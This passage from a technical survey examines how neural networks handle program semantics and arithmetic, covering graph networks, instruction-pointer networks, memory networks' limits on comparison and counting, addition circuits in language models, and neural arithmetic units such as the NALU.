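A gated graph neural network starts by giving every node a vector for its text and type. At each step, every node sends messages along its links and adds up the messages it receives, and a small recurrent unit uses the sum to update the node's vector. Allamanis and colleagues ran eight steps, so information could travel at most eight links.

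Their main test hides one use of a variable in real C# code and asks which variable belongs there. The data came from 29 open-source projects with 2.9 million lines. These are the accuracies, first for files from projects the network had seen in training and then for entirely new projects:

| Network | Known projects | New projects |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network on nearby tokens | 50.0% | 28.9% |
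| Recurrent network on all uses of each variable | 73.7% | 60.2% |
| Graph network | 85.5% | 78.2% |

On known projects, the graph network dropped to 55.3% when it had only the tree and the order of the tokens, barely better than reading the nearby text. With only the other links, including those for data flow, it still reached 78.4%. This is a reason for caution about the bag of paths, because the network could not work out where each value comes from in eight steps without the data-flow links, even though the tree contains everything needed to do so.

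The test also doesn't require the network to work out scope in the programmer's sense. A compiler has already removed every variable that is out of scope or has the wrong type, leaving an average of 3.8 wrong candidates per location. The network only has to judge which of the remaining variables fits the code's purpose, and it does this well enough to be useful. When Allamanis and colleagues reviewed places where its confident prediction differed from the programmer's choice, they found six real bugs, three in the database RavenDB and three in Microsoft's C# compiler.

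The work of Suneja and colleagues comes closest to testing scope for this family. Their graph networks scored about 0.99 on s-bAbI, but a harmless later assignment misled one of them. That network cannot have been using its data-flow links correctly, because doing so would have led it to ignore the assignment.

### Following an instruction pointer

A computer running a program keeps an instruction pointer, which marks the line to run next. *Learning to Execute Programs with Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Networks* (Bieber, Sutton and colleagues, 2020) introduces a network that imitates this pointer but spreads it over several lines at once. Keeping a single state and picking one branch at every `if` would require an argmax, which blocks gradient descent, as it did in the 2014 memory network.

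At step t, each line n has a weight p_t(n), which says how much of the pointer is on that line, and its own state h_t(n), which says what the variables hold if the program has got there. One step works as follows:

a(n) = RNN(h_t−1(n), line n)

b(n→n₁), b(n→n₂) = softmax(D a(n))

p_t(n) = Σ_m p_t−1(m) b(m→n)

h_t(n) = Σ_m p_t−1(m) b(m→n) a(m)

The first equation uses a recurrent network to run line n on its state. The second uses a learned matrix D to divide the pointer between the two possible next lines. If only one line can follow, it gets the whole pointer. The last two equations sum what arrives at each line from every line m that can lead to it.

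Suppose an `if` sets x to 5 in one branch and 50 in the other, and the network splits the pointer evenly between them. When the branches meet, the state is half of "x is 5" plus half of "x is 50". If the network represents the two possibilities in separate dimensions, the sum keeps both, rather like a static analyser's range. If it represents x as one quantity, the sum is 27.5, which is within the bounds of a 30-cell array, although 50 is not.

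Bieber and colleagues tested this on programs they generated in a small part of Python, with `if` statements, loops and arithmetic on one main variable. The network had to give the variable's final value, modulo 1,000. It trained on 5 million programs of up to 10 lines, and the test programs had 20 to 100 lines. In a second version of the task, one line was hidden and the network still had to give the final value.

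| Network | Whole program | One line hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network shown the true sequence of lines | 66.4% | not tested |
| Instruction-pointer network | 62.1% | 29.1% |
| The same, without running each line | 50.7% | 20.7% |
| Recurrent network, line by line | 32.0% | 11.5% |
| Instruction-pointer network without the pointer | 28.1% | 8.1% |
| Gated graph neural network | 16.0% | 5.7% |

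Removing the pointer lowers the score by 34 points and removing the step that runs each line lowers it by 11, so most of the advantage comes from following control flow. The gated graph network, the type that Allamanis and colleagues used for naming and choosing variables, scores lowest, so passing messages around a graph evidently isn't equivalent to running the program.

The trained network also found shortcuts. In one example it ran the body of a loop once where the real program runs it seven times, and still gave the right answer. In a sense it had to take shortcuts, because Bieber and colleagues allowed it too few steps to follow most programs in full.

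Bieber and colleagues ran the most direct test of control flow in either family, but it leaves out two parts of the s-bAbI problem. The input includes the control-flow graph and each line's indentation, so the network never has to work out which lines an `if` governs. Every program also starts from a known number, so every condition has one right answer. The network learned to usually put nearly all of the pointer on one branch. An s-bAbI condition that depends on `rand()` instead requires the network to track both branches and check the worse one, which Bieber and colleagues did not test.

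### How much of the structure matters

*What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2026) separated two ways of giving a small transformer the structure of a graph. The model answered questions about films, actors and directors, with some answers three links away. A mask let each item attend only to the items directly linked to it, and learned weights encoded the type of each link.

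The plain transformer answered 12.9% of three-link questions correctly. Adjusting attention by link type alone left accuracy at 12.9%. The mask alone raised it to 85.4%, and the mask together with all the learned weights raised it to 92.6%. Petersen and colleagues attribute the mask's effect to each layer moving information exactly one link, so that three layers follow three links. The plain transformer has to learn this arrangement.

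On one-link questions the weights mattered more, raising accuracy from 45.4% to 63.5%. The result supports the idea that a network gains most from information about where to look. Whether that carries over to programs remains open, because a graph of films has no branches and its links always hold, while in a program the question is often whether a link holds at all.

### Variables in a transformer without added structure

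A transformer can learn to look up variables without an architecture built to track state and scope. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, and a last line that queries one variable's value. Finding that value takes up to four steps, and other chains of assignments serve as distractions. The model has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, far more than any memory network discussed here.

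The model learned in three stages. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and got 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the model had started to answer with the number on the first or second line, where long chains tend to begin. Much later, accuracy jumped again and ended above 99.9%.

To find out how the final model works, Wu and colleagues ran it on a program, replaced one internal vector with the corresponding vector from a copy of the program with a different starting number, and checked whether the answer changed to the new number. They found that the number moves along the chain. In the middle layers it moves from `k = 2` to the k in `j = k`, then to the j in `w = j`, and finally to the question. MemN2N follows such a chain backwards from the question and keeps its slots fixed, whereas in this model the stored vectors pick up the value.

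The model seems to track only the variables needed for the answer. It does not keep a full table of them, which is what the Entity Network's slots are supposed to do. Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the current value of every variable from the model's vectors after each line, and the best classifier got 31% of the values right.

The general method also handled chains of up to 13 steps. But when the answer is on the first line, the model still uses the early shortcut, and accuracy falls sharply if the program is shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The overall score of 99.9% on programs of the usual length does not reflect this problem.

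All of these programs run from top to bottom, with no conditions, loops or blocks, so the experiment shows that a transformer can learn binding but does not test scope. The stories about beliefs are better evidence on scope, since large language models now handle many of them from plain text.

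## Arithmetic: what a memory network does with numbers

Once a network has found the value of an index and the length of an array, it still has to compare them. Recognising a number, comparing two numbers, combining them into a new one and counting are different abilities, and MemN2N's equations make some much easier than others.

### Numbers as tokens

MemN2N treats a number like any other word, with its own column in every embedding matrix, so the network learns how to embed a number only from training examples that contain it. A number outside the vocabulary has no column, so Sestili and colleagues had to replace such numbers with a known token.

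The same limit applies to the answers, which the network chooses from a fixed list of words. If "five" is on the list but is never the right answer in training, every training question lowers that word's score, so the network will not learn to answer "five", however well it processes the story.

### Comparing two numbers

After the last hop, the state is the encoded question plus everything the hops returned:

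u(K+1) = u(1) + o(1) + … + o(K)

The network answers "safe" rather than "unsafe" if (W_safe − W_unsafe) · u(K+1) is positive. This is a linear test, which multiplies each entry of the state u(K+1) by a fixed number and adds the results. It can compute the length minus the index, but only if the state represents the two numbers separately.

A plain sum of word vectors may not preserve which number belongs to which variable. The lines `char a[24];` and `int i = 30;` contain the same words as `char a[30];` and `int i = 24;`. A hop that gives both lines equal weight returns the same vector for each pair, although a write to `a[i]` is unsafe with the first pair and safe with the second.

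Position encoding removes the ambiguity. In `char a[24];` the number is the fourth of six tokens, and in `int i = 30;` it is the fourth of five. With two dimensions, the published formula multiplies every word's first entry by 0.5 and its second entry by the word's relative position, which is 4/6 for the length and 4/5 for the index. Let C store the number n as (n, n) and every other word as zero. If one hop reads the length and another reads the index, both through this C, the state gains

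dimension 1: 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 30 = 27

dimension 2: 4/6 × 24 + 4/5 × 30 = 40

The test 22 × 27 − 15 × 40 gives −6, which is 24 − 30, so the write is unsafe. With the two numbers swapped, dimension 2 holds 39.2 and the same test gives 6. Adjacent sharing is another option, because each hop has its own content matrix and can write its number into a different dimension.

The attention weights also have to be equal. If the length gets a total weight of 0.6 and the index 0.4, the test computes 0.6 × 24 − 0.4 × 30 = 2.4, and the network wrongly answers "safe".

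### Sums, products and the larger of two values

A linear test handles a sum just as well. Suppose a program contains `x = 12;` and `y = x + 7;` and writes to cell y of a 20-cell array. The write is safe because 20 − 12 − 7 = 1 is positive, and the network can check this without producing the number 19. It could also output 19 if that is one of its answer words. When the state holds a value v, the network can give each number s the score 2sv − s². The s² term needs a constant, which the encoded question supplies. For v = 19, the scores of 18, 19 and 20 are 360, 361 and 360. Sums over many lines are harder in practice, as MemN2N's errors on the grid task showed.

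This scheme does not work for products. Suppose the limit is 20 and the state holds the two factors as quantities. The pairs (1, 9) and (9, 1) must get positive scores because their product, 9, is below the limit. The pair (5, 5) lies halfway between them, so a linear test gives it the average of their scores, which is also positive, even though 5 × 5 = 25 is above the limit.

A linear test fails in the same way when safety depends on the larger of two values. Suppose a branch sets an index to one of two values and the array has 50 cells. The pairs (12, 80) and (80, 12) are both unsafe. The pair halfway between them, (46, 46), is safe, but a linear test that rejects the first two will also reject it. A loop that raises an index to a limit has the same problem, because checking the next write means comparing the larger of the starting value and the limit with the array's length.

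Either case can work if the embeddings use a different scale instead of being proportional to the numbers. If they store logarithms, a product becomes a sum, and log 5 + log 5 exceeds log 20 because 5 × 5 exceeds 20. If they store 3ⁿ, the larger value dominates the sum, because 3ᵃ + 3ᵇ is below 3ᴸ exactly when the whole numbers a and b are both below L. But for numbers up to 99, the entries would have to be as large as about 10⁴⁷, which gradient descent is unlikely to reach in small steps.

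No scale works for a product and a sum together. Take writes to cell a × b + c of an array of length L:

| a | b | c | L | Cell | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | safe |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 9 | safe |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | unsafe |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 17 | unsafe |

In every column from a to L, the two safe rows contain the same numbers as the two unsafe rows. A test that adds one term for each number therefore gives both pairs the same total. Separating the pairs would require a positive total for the safe rows but not for the unsafe rows, so no test of this kind can do it, whatever the embeddings.

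The attention weights can depend on the numbers, contrary to what this argument assumes. A hop might score lines with larger numbers higher, so that the read returns something close to the maximum. If the score rises by 0.1 per unit, the line with 80 gets a weight of 0.999 against the line with 12. But when the values are close, the read returns something near their average. For 48 and 50 it returns 49.1, which looks like a safe index in a 50-cell array numbered from 0, although the true maximum, 50, is out of bounds.

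Setting the negative entries of the state to zero between hops, as the larger MemN2N does, also lets a memory network check a maximum. If a hop leaves a − 49 and b − 49 in the state, the values 12 and 80 become 0 and 31, while 46 and 46 become 0 and 0. A write to the 50-cell array is safe only if both entries are zero. A memory network therefore needs spare hops or a nonlinearity to check a maximum. The s-bAbI networks scored only slightly better on conditional writes than a rule that compares one of the two values, so they may not have learned either method.

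### Counting

Counting is difficult because attention weights add up to 1. In *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018) compare a picture of one cat with a picture of two copies of that cat. The cat in the first picture gets a weight of 1, and each cat in the second gets 0.5. The weighted average is the same vector both times, so the number of cats is lost. They argue that reading again doesn't help, because the weight on one cat does not depend on the other.

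A memory network can miscount when asked "How many objects is Daniel holding?" Suppose it answers "one" after "Daniel took the apple" and also after "Daniel took the milk". If a story contains both lines and every hop weights them equally, the final state lies halfway between the states for the two shorter stories. An answer word that has the highest score at two points also has the highest score everywhere on the line between them, so the network answers "one" again, although Daniel is holding two objects.

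*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves a related result for transformers without position information. Their attention preserves only the proportion of each item in a sequence, so they cannot distinguish "10" from "1100", which has twice as many ones.

The count does survive if some of the weight leaks to other slots. The more lines match, the more weight they take from the rest. Take a memory of 50 slots in which every line that doesn't match scores 0, and compare a weak match, with a score of 2.3, to a strong one with a score of 9.2. The table gives the total weight on the matching lines:

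| Matching lines | Weak match | Strong match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.169 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 0.998 |

The total varies clearly with the count when the match is weak but barely changes when the match is strong. Learning to pick out the right lines precisely therefore makes them harder for the network to count.

The total weight on the matching slots also depends on how many other slots there are. Two matches among ten lines give the same weight as three among fifteen, so to count matches, the network needs the other slots to contribute a fixed amount to the softmax. Sukhbaatar and colleagues padded their stories to a fixed size with a null symbol whose embedding is always zero. If those empty slots take part in the softmax, they could provide this fixed amount. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) shows that an extra token at the start of the text can do the same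 in transformers.

In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) worked out how well a single attention layer can count this way. If one extra token has γ times the weight of each counted item and nothing else is in the text, n items get a total weight of n/(n + γ). This weight grows by a smaller step with each added item, so a linear formula that outputs the count as a number can never be exact. Its output can still round to the right count if γ is on the order of the square of the longest length, which keeps the steps nearly equal.

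A layer with a separate output vector for each possible count can be exact, because it only has to distinguish neighbouring counts. MemN2N has this kind of output, with one row of W each for "one", "two" and "three". However, every count needs its own row, and the margin between neighbouring answers shrinks as the maximum length grows. In the networks that Shaffy and colleagues trained, which also normalised the result of the read, the smallest margin fell from about 10⁻³ for lengths up to 100 to 10⁻⁶ for lengths up to 1,000.

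Transformers can also recover the count after the read. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a construction whose feed-forward layer undoes the division by the total. The layer's width must grow in proportion to n, and the standard MemN2N has no such layer.

Dropping the softmax removes the problem. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) attributes a standard transformer's failure to count to softmax, which gives each of d matching items a weight of 1/d instead of 1. MemN2N first trains without softmax, in a phase called the linear start. Three matching lines then add three times as much to the state as one, so the network could count exactly until the softmax is restored. With 10,000 training questions, the linear start cut the error on bAbI's counting task from 5.7% to 3.2%. With 1,000 questions, the error fell only from 21.6% to 20.3%, which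 is within the usual variation between runs.

### What the bAbI scores show about numbers

Even the extended network that Weston and colleagues trained with the supporting facts marked needed 10,000 questions to pass the counting task. Extra hops helped MemN2N count when it had 10,000 training questions per task, but with 1,000, one hop worked best. With 10,000, the jointly trained network got 14.8% of counting questions wrong with one hop, 10.5% with two and 6.1% with three.

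Passing this task requires very little counting. With three objects in a typical task, a person could be holding only eight different sets, and a network could learn an answer for each. The same simulator produces the training and test questions, so no test question requires a count beyond the trained range. The scores therefore don't show whether a network that handles three objects could handle seven.

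Size reasoning requires the network to chain comparisons stated in the text, and it involves no numbers. Word order matters here, as in the array example, because the network must know which object is smaller. With 10,000 training questions, position encoding lowered MemN2N's error from 41.3% to 7.4%.

Positional reasoning comes closer to arithmetic. If a red square is on top of a blue square and a red sphere is to the right of the blue square, the sphere's offset from the red square is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), one step right and one step down. A linear state can represent such a sum.

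The yes/no answer is harder. If +1 means right and −1 means left, both for the sphere's position and for the direction in the question, the answer is "yes" when the two signs agree. A test that adds one term for the facts and one for the question cannot separate "yes" from "no", because the scores of the two "yes" cases add up to the same total as those of the two "no" cases, as in the table of array writes. A nonlinearity can separate them. The signs sum to 2 or −2 when they agree and to 0 when they don't. If the state holds this sum and its negative in two entries, setting negative entries to zero and adding the two gives 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

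This may be why the larger MemN2N, with its nonlinearity, made fewer than half as many errors on positional reasoning. The idea of adding a nonlinearity came from *Towards Neural Network-based Reasoning* (2015), which picked positional reasoning and path finding as the two most challenging bAbI tasks. The derivation also fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a network still did badly on positional questions when given only the supporting facts.

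Later networks nearly eliminated these errors. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) reports error rates of 0.30% on counting, 0.61% on positional reasoning and 0.26% on size reasoning, averaged over ten runs with 10,000 training questions per task. The questions still cover only the same small world of objects.

### How language models add

A language model can add two numbers without writing any steps. Some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, use one token for each number up to 999, much as MemN2N does. They differ from MemN2N in what they learn about those tokens and in the feed-forward layers that process them.

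*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It found that the models' internal vector for each number has a part that grows steadily with the number and parts that trace circles, repeating every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these parts form a kind of helix.

Numbers can be added as angles on a circle, like a clock face. A dial with ten marks, 36 degrees apart, gives the last digit of 17 + 35. The 7 is at 252 degrees and the 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, or mark 2. On a dial with 100 marks, 17 is at 61.2 degrees and 35 is at 126. These add up to 187.2 degrees, which is mark 52.

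To test whether a model uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the first number changed, then inserted a vector for the original number, rebuilt from nine components. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.2, while the complete vector raised it by 8.3. Attention moves the two numbers to the end of the prompt, and feed-forward layers then combine them and produce the answer.

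Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. MemN2N's update has no step that multiplies two numbers it has read, although purpose-built modules can supply one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the feed-forward layers use this identity but could not isolate the calculation.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They then swapped one group's activity between two sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so a successful swap of the units neurons makes the model answer the first sum with 573. In Llama 3 8B, swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds, so the groups are only part of the mechanism. Carrying seems to happen elsewhere. When the units neurons came from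 a sum that carries a 1, the units digit usually changed but the tens digit did not go up.

Gemma 4 12B works differently. It writes its answers one digit at a time, but Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond the Readout* that it already holds the whole result before it writes the first digit. They edited a part of its internal vector that the output layer cannot read, replacing the content for an answer such as 52 with that for 57. The model still wrote 5, but in 77.6% of cases its most probable next digit came from the new answer, here 7. The directions most closely aligned with the circles recovered only 23% of the effect of editing the answer in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B, so the trigonometric account does not fully carry over.

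Accuracy depends on the model and the numbers. On sums of numbers up to 99, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%, and all three did worse with larger numbers. The four models that Baeumel and colleagues tested scored between 98.5% and 100% on three-digit additions, but those sums involved no carrying. These models are much smaller than today's strongest ones, so the figures don't show how reliable mental addition is in the strongest models.

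Multiplication is less well understood. Juan and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because its effects were weaker and spread over more layers. When Gemma multiplied a number up to 99 by a single digit, its internal vectors indicated the rough size of the product in earlier layers and the exact value only in later layers.

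## Modules and tools that compute

MemN2N has no component for arithmetic. After their experiments on s-bAbI, Sestili and colleagues pointed to a possible remedy, the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU). This layer takes in numbers as quantities and needs no embedding for each one.

*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (Trask, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes a module designed to handle numbers larger than those seen in training. Ordinary networks do this badly even when they only have to copy a number. Trask and colleagues trained small networks to output their own input for numbers from −5 to 5, then tested them on whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. Always answering 0 would give an average error of 500. Networks with the tanh nonlinearity, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, had an average error of 494. Networks with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, had an average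 error of 84. Networks without a nonlinearity had an average error below 0.0001.

### The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit

A NALU takes a list of numbers x and produces a number y in five steps:

W = tanh(Ŵ) × σ(M̂)

a = W · x

m = exp(W · ln(|x| + ε))

g = σ(G · x)

y = g × a + (1 − g) × m

Ŵ, M̂ and G are learned, and the first line multiplies entry by entry. The resulting weights lie between −1 and 1, and are close to −1, 0 or 1 when the learned numbers are large. For instance, the weight is 0.85 if an entry of Ŵ and the matching entry of M̂ are both 2, and 0.993 if both are 5. A weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it and 0 ignores it. The second line is the additive path, and a layer with only this path is called a Neural Accumulator (NAC). The third line does the same with the logarithms of the inputs, so adding becomes multiplying and subtracting becomes dividing. The small constant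 ε prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The gate g selects between the two paths.

Suppose a program contains `x = 12;` and `y = x + 7;`, and the inputs are 12, 7 and an irrelevant 50. With weights of 1, 1 and 0, the additive path gives 12 + 7 = 19. With the same weights, the multiplicative path gives exp(ln 12 + ln 7) = 12 × 7 = 84. A gate of 1 outputs the sum, and a gate of 0 the product. A gate of 0.99 outputs 0.99 × 19 + 0.01 × 84 = 19.65, which rounds to 20 instead of 19.

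The weights must be just as precise. If the two weights of 1 are 0.95 instead, the sum becomes 18.05 and the product 67.3, which is 20% too small. The product's percentage error grows with the size of the numbers, so the same weights turn 1,200 × 700 = 840,000 into about 425,000, which is 49% too small.

### Results beyond the training range

In their main test, Trask and colleagues gave the network 100 numbers. The target was a function of two sums, a and b, each taken over a fixed part of the list. The network had to find out which numbers belong to each sum and what to do with the two totals. In a second version the numbers arrived over time, in sequences of 10 steps during training and 1,000 steps in the test. These are the errors outside the training range, on a scale where an untrained network scores 100:

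| Function | Standard network, one list | NALU, one list | LSTM, long sequences | NALU, long sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 42.6 | 0.0 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| a − b | 29.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| a × b | 10.1 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |
| a / b | 37.2 | 0.7 | 95.6 | over 999 |
| a² | 47.0 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 |

The table somewhat overstates the NALU's advantage. It includes only the standard network that did best inside the training range, but the paper's appendix lists four others, each with a nonlinearity, that also score 0.0 on a + b. None of them gets below 5.0 on a × b. The appendix also gives the NALU a mean squared error of 2,805 on a² for long sequences, against 336,876 for an untrained network, so its score on this scale is 0.8, not 0.0.

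Another task was to turn phrases such as "five hundred and fifteen" into numbers between 0 and 1,000. An LSTM read the words, and a final layer produced the number. With an ordinary final layer, the average error was 0.003 on the 169 training phrases and 29.4 on 631 new ones, so the network had memorised the training set. With a NALU as the final layer, the errors were 0.12 and 0.41. With a NAC, which can only add and subtract, they were 80.0 and 114.3, and Trask and colleagues conclude that multiplication matters for this task. The NALU network also gave sensible estimates partway through a phrase. While reading "twenty seven and eighty", a form of phrase that never appeared in training, it output 18.2, 27.0, 29.1 and 106.1, ending close to the correct 107.

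It is less clear that the NALU did arithmetic here. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2022), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, point out that the NALU received the LSTM's internal vector instead of numbers, so it may have used part of its capacity to decode that vector. The test phrases also stay within the range of the training phrases.

The program-evaluation task comes closest to s-bAbI. The network must output the result of a program containing `if` statements, additions and subtractions. An LSTM reads the program and sets the NALU's weights and gate at every step, so the operation can depend on the text. Trask and colleagues trained on two-digit numbers and tested on three- and four-digit numbers. The LSTM, the Differentiable Neural Computer and a third recurrent network all solved the task in the trained range, but only the network with the NALU kept working on larger numbers.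 The paper plots these scores, averaged over ten runs, but does not list the values.

An arithmetic layer helps less if the rest of the network can bypass it. In another experiment, an agent had to reach a square on a grid at an exact time, given as a number. Training used times from 5 to 12. An agent without a NAC got worse for times above 13. An agent with one did well up to 19 but then failed, never reaching the square for times above 20. The agent's LSTM also received the number directly, and Trask and colleagues suspect that it still did part of the counting.

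### How often training succeeds

An arithmetic layer that can represent the right rule does not necessarily learn it. In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) ran 4,800 experiments to measure how often it does. They trained on numbers between 1 and 2 and tested on numbers between 2 and 6. A run succeeded only if its test error was below that of a nearly perfect solution whose summing weights are off by 0.00001. Each run had 5 million training steps, and the table gives the share of 100 runs that succeeded. Madsen and Johansen later designed the units in the last two rows.

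| Unit | a × b | a / b | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 0% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| NALU's multiplicative path, after a NAC | 31% | 0% | | |
| NAC | | | 100% | 100% |
| Plain linear layers | | | 100% | 7% |
| Neural Addition Unit | | | 100% | 100% |
| Neural Multiplication Unit, after an addition unit | 98% | | | |

Madsen and Johansen say their results do not contradict the original ones, but show how strongly the outcome depends on random starting values. A network that learns the rule in one run out of many can look excellent if only that run is reported. MemN2N's published scores likewise come from the best of ten runs.

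The gate causes much of the trouble, since the NAC alone succeeds every time on addition and the whole NALU only 14% of the time. Madsen and Johansen (2020) found in *Neural Arithmetic Units* that both paths start to learn, and then the gate settles on one more or less at random. If it closes the correct path, no gradient reaches that path and training cannot recover.

Merely allowing division also makes multiplication harder to learn. The multiplicative path raises each input to the power of its weight, so an input near zero with a negative weight produces a huge number. For example, an irrelevant input of 0.0001 with a weight of −0.5 multiplies the output by 100. Weights pass through such values early in training.

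The unit fails on negative numbers for a different reason. The multiplication path takes the absolute value of each input before the logarithm, so it computes −12 × 7 as 84. The gate also depends on the inputs' signs. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a gate of 0.9 for the inputs (2, 2) must be 0.1 for (−2, −2), so the unit would mostly add the first pair and mostly multiply the second.

### Repairs and successors

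Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020), in *iNALU*, kept the design but fixed several of its parts. Their unit works out the sign of a product separately, gives each path its own weights and makes the gate independent of the inputs. If the error stops improving, training restarts from new random weights, up to nine times. A penalty pushes the weights and gate away from intermediate values. In one run on addition without this penalty, the unit had a mean squared error of 0.0006 on the training range and 4 × 10¹¹ outside it. After five more rounds of training with the penalty, the error outside the range fell to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. In the test with two sums, the improved unit learned addition, subtraction and multiplication in nearly all runs, but it never learned division.

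Madsen and Johansen replaced both paths. Their Neural Addition Unit is a linear layer whose weights training clips to the range from −1 to 1, with a penalty for values between −1, 0 and 1. Their Neural Multiplication Unit avoids logarithms:

y = Π_i (W_i x_i + 1 − W_i)

An input with a weight of 1 enters the product unchanged, and an input with a weight of 0 is replaced by a factor of 1. The unit can handle negative inputs but cannot divide. The researchers dropped the gate, which left the choice between adding and multiplying unsolved. They also saw a network avoid the intended weights when multiplying handwritten digits. It could represent the image of a 9 as 81 and give it a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. They added another penalty to stop this.

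*Neural Power Units* (2020) brought division back by using complex numbers. Each negative input adds an angle of π, and the cosine of the total gives the sign, so one negative input gives cos π = −1 and two give cos 2π = 1. Mistry and colleagues rate this the best unit for division, though it would still perform poorly on inputs close to zero.

Mistry and colleagues compared the units on the simplest task, two inputs and one operation, with 25 runs for each of nine training ranges. The addition unit solved addition and subtraction in every run. The multiplication unit had trouble with some negative ranges, and no unit solved division for all nine ranges. With eight irrelevant inputs added to the two relevant ones, the addition unit failed to learn addition from numbers between 1.1 and 1.2. Most of a memory network's inputs are also irrelevant, since only two or three of its 50 slots matter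 for a question. Work on such layers continues with *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025), which uses a clipping step similar to iNALU's.

For buffer overflows, the most useful relative of the NALU is one that compares. The Neural Status Register, which Faber and Wattenhofer proposed in 2020 and Mistry and colleagues describe, picks two numbers from its inputs, subtracts one from the other and computes

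sign = tanh(λd)

zero = 1 − 2 tanh(λd)²

where d is the difference and λ is a fixed scale. With λ = 1, a length of 24 and an index of 30 give a sign of almost exactly −1. Equal numbers give a sign of 0 and a zero signal of 1. A learned combination of the two signals can then represent "less than", "equal to" or "at most". The unit learned such comparisons for whole numbers and fractions and also handled numbers beyond the training range, although it found "equal" and "not equal" difficult. A recurrent version learned to find the smallest number in a list, again including cases outside the training range. That bears on s-bAbI's conditional writes. If a branch can leave an index at either of two values, the write is safe when the smaller of the two margins, length minus index, is positive.

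### Choosing from built-in operations

A network can learn when to use an adder that already works instead of learning to add. The Neural Programmer (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015), an early example, learns by gradient descent which operations to apply. But gradient descent needs a choice that can change gradually, so the network gives each operation a weight and mixes the results. Given 12 and 7, a network that puts 0.9 of its weight on "add" and 0.1 on "subtract" outputs 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 5 = 17.6, which is neither the sum nor the difference.

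Reinforcement learning lets a network make a definite choice, because it needs only a reward for the final result. Chen and others used it in 2018 to train a network that breaks an expression into steps and passes each one to a specialised module. According to Mistry and colleagues, the network learned expressions of length 5 perfectly but could not learn length 20, and it had particular trouble with division. Unlike a NALU, it needs the operation symbols in its input. The C programs in s-bAbI include these symbols, so this would be a smaller handicap there than on a task that supplies only numbers.

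*Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) builds an exact binary adder into the network and freezes it so that later training cannot damage it. Multiplying two N-bit numbers takes 2N steps. Only a small controller is trained, and at each step it chooses whether to add and where to shift the partial result. Each sum is guaranteed to be correct, and the product is correct whenever the controller chooses correctly.

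### Writing out the steps or calling a tool

Large language models now do long arithmetic mostly by writing out the steps, and they seldom make mistakes. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten of them on 220 problems, which involved adding numbers of up to 1,000 digits and multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and made their errors on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones, so a reader would have had to redo the sums to find them.

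Calling a calculator program removes these errors. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) describes handing multiplication to an external service as a common approach, and notes that language models do arithmetic better on numbers that occur often in their training text. The model still has to recognise when it needs a calculation and write the right one. Mohsenvand measured both skills in a 0.8-billion-parameter language model that he trained to call a calculator in the middle of a reply. It made the call in 98.9% of the cases that needed one, compared with 80.9% for the model before this training, when shown four examples. It wrote the correct calculation for 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems.

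For a question about C code, the corresponding mistake would be to give the calculator the wrong pair of numbers. An exact comparison of the index with 31 doesn't help if a later line changed the array's length to 48 before the program created the array.

### Arithmetic with a proof

Test scores on random numbers can hide rare failures. Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU, published in 2015, learned binary addition from 20-digit examples and still worked at 2,000 digits. In later tests, it failed on sums with long chains of carries, which random numbers seldom produce. Several recent results use proofs instead of such tests.

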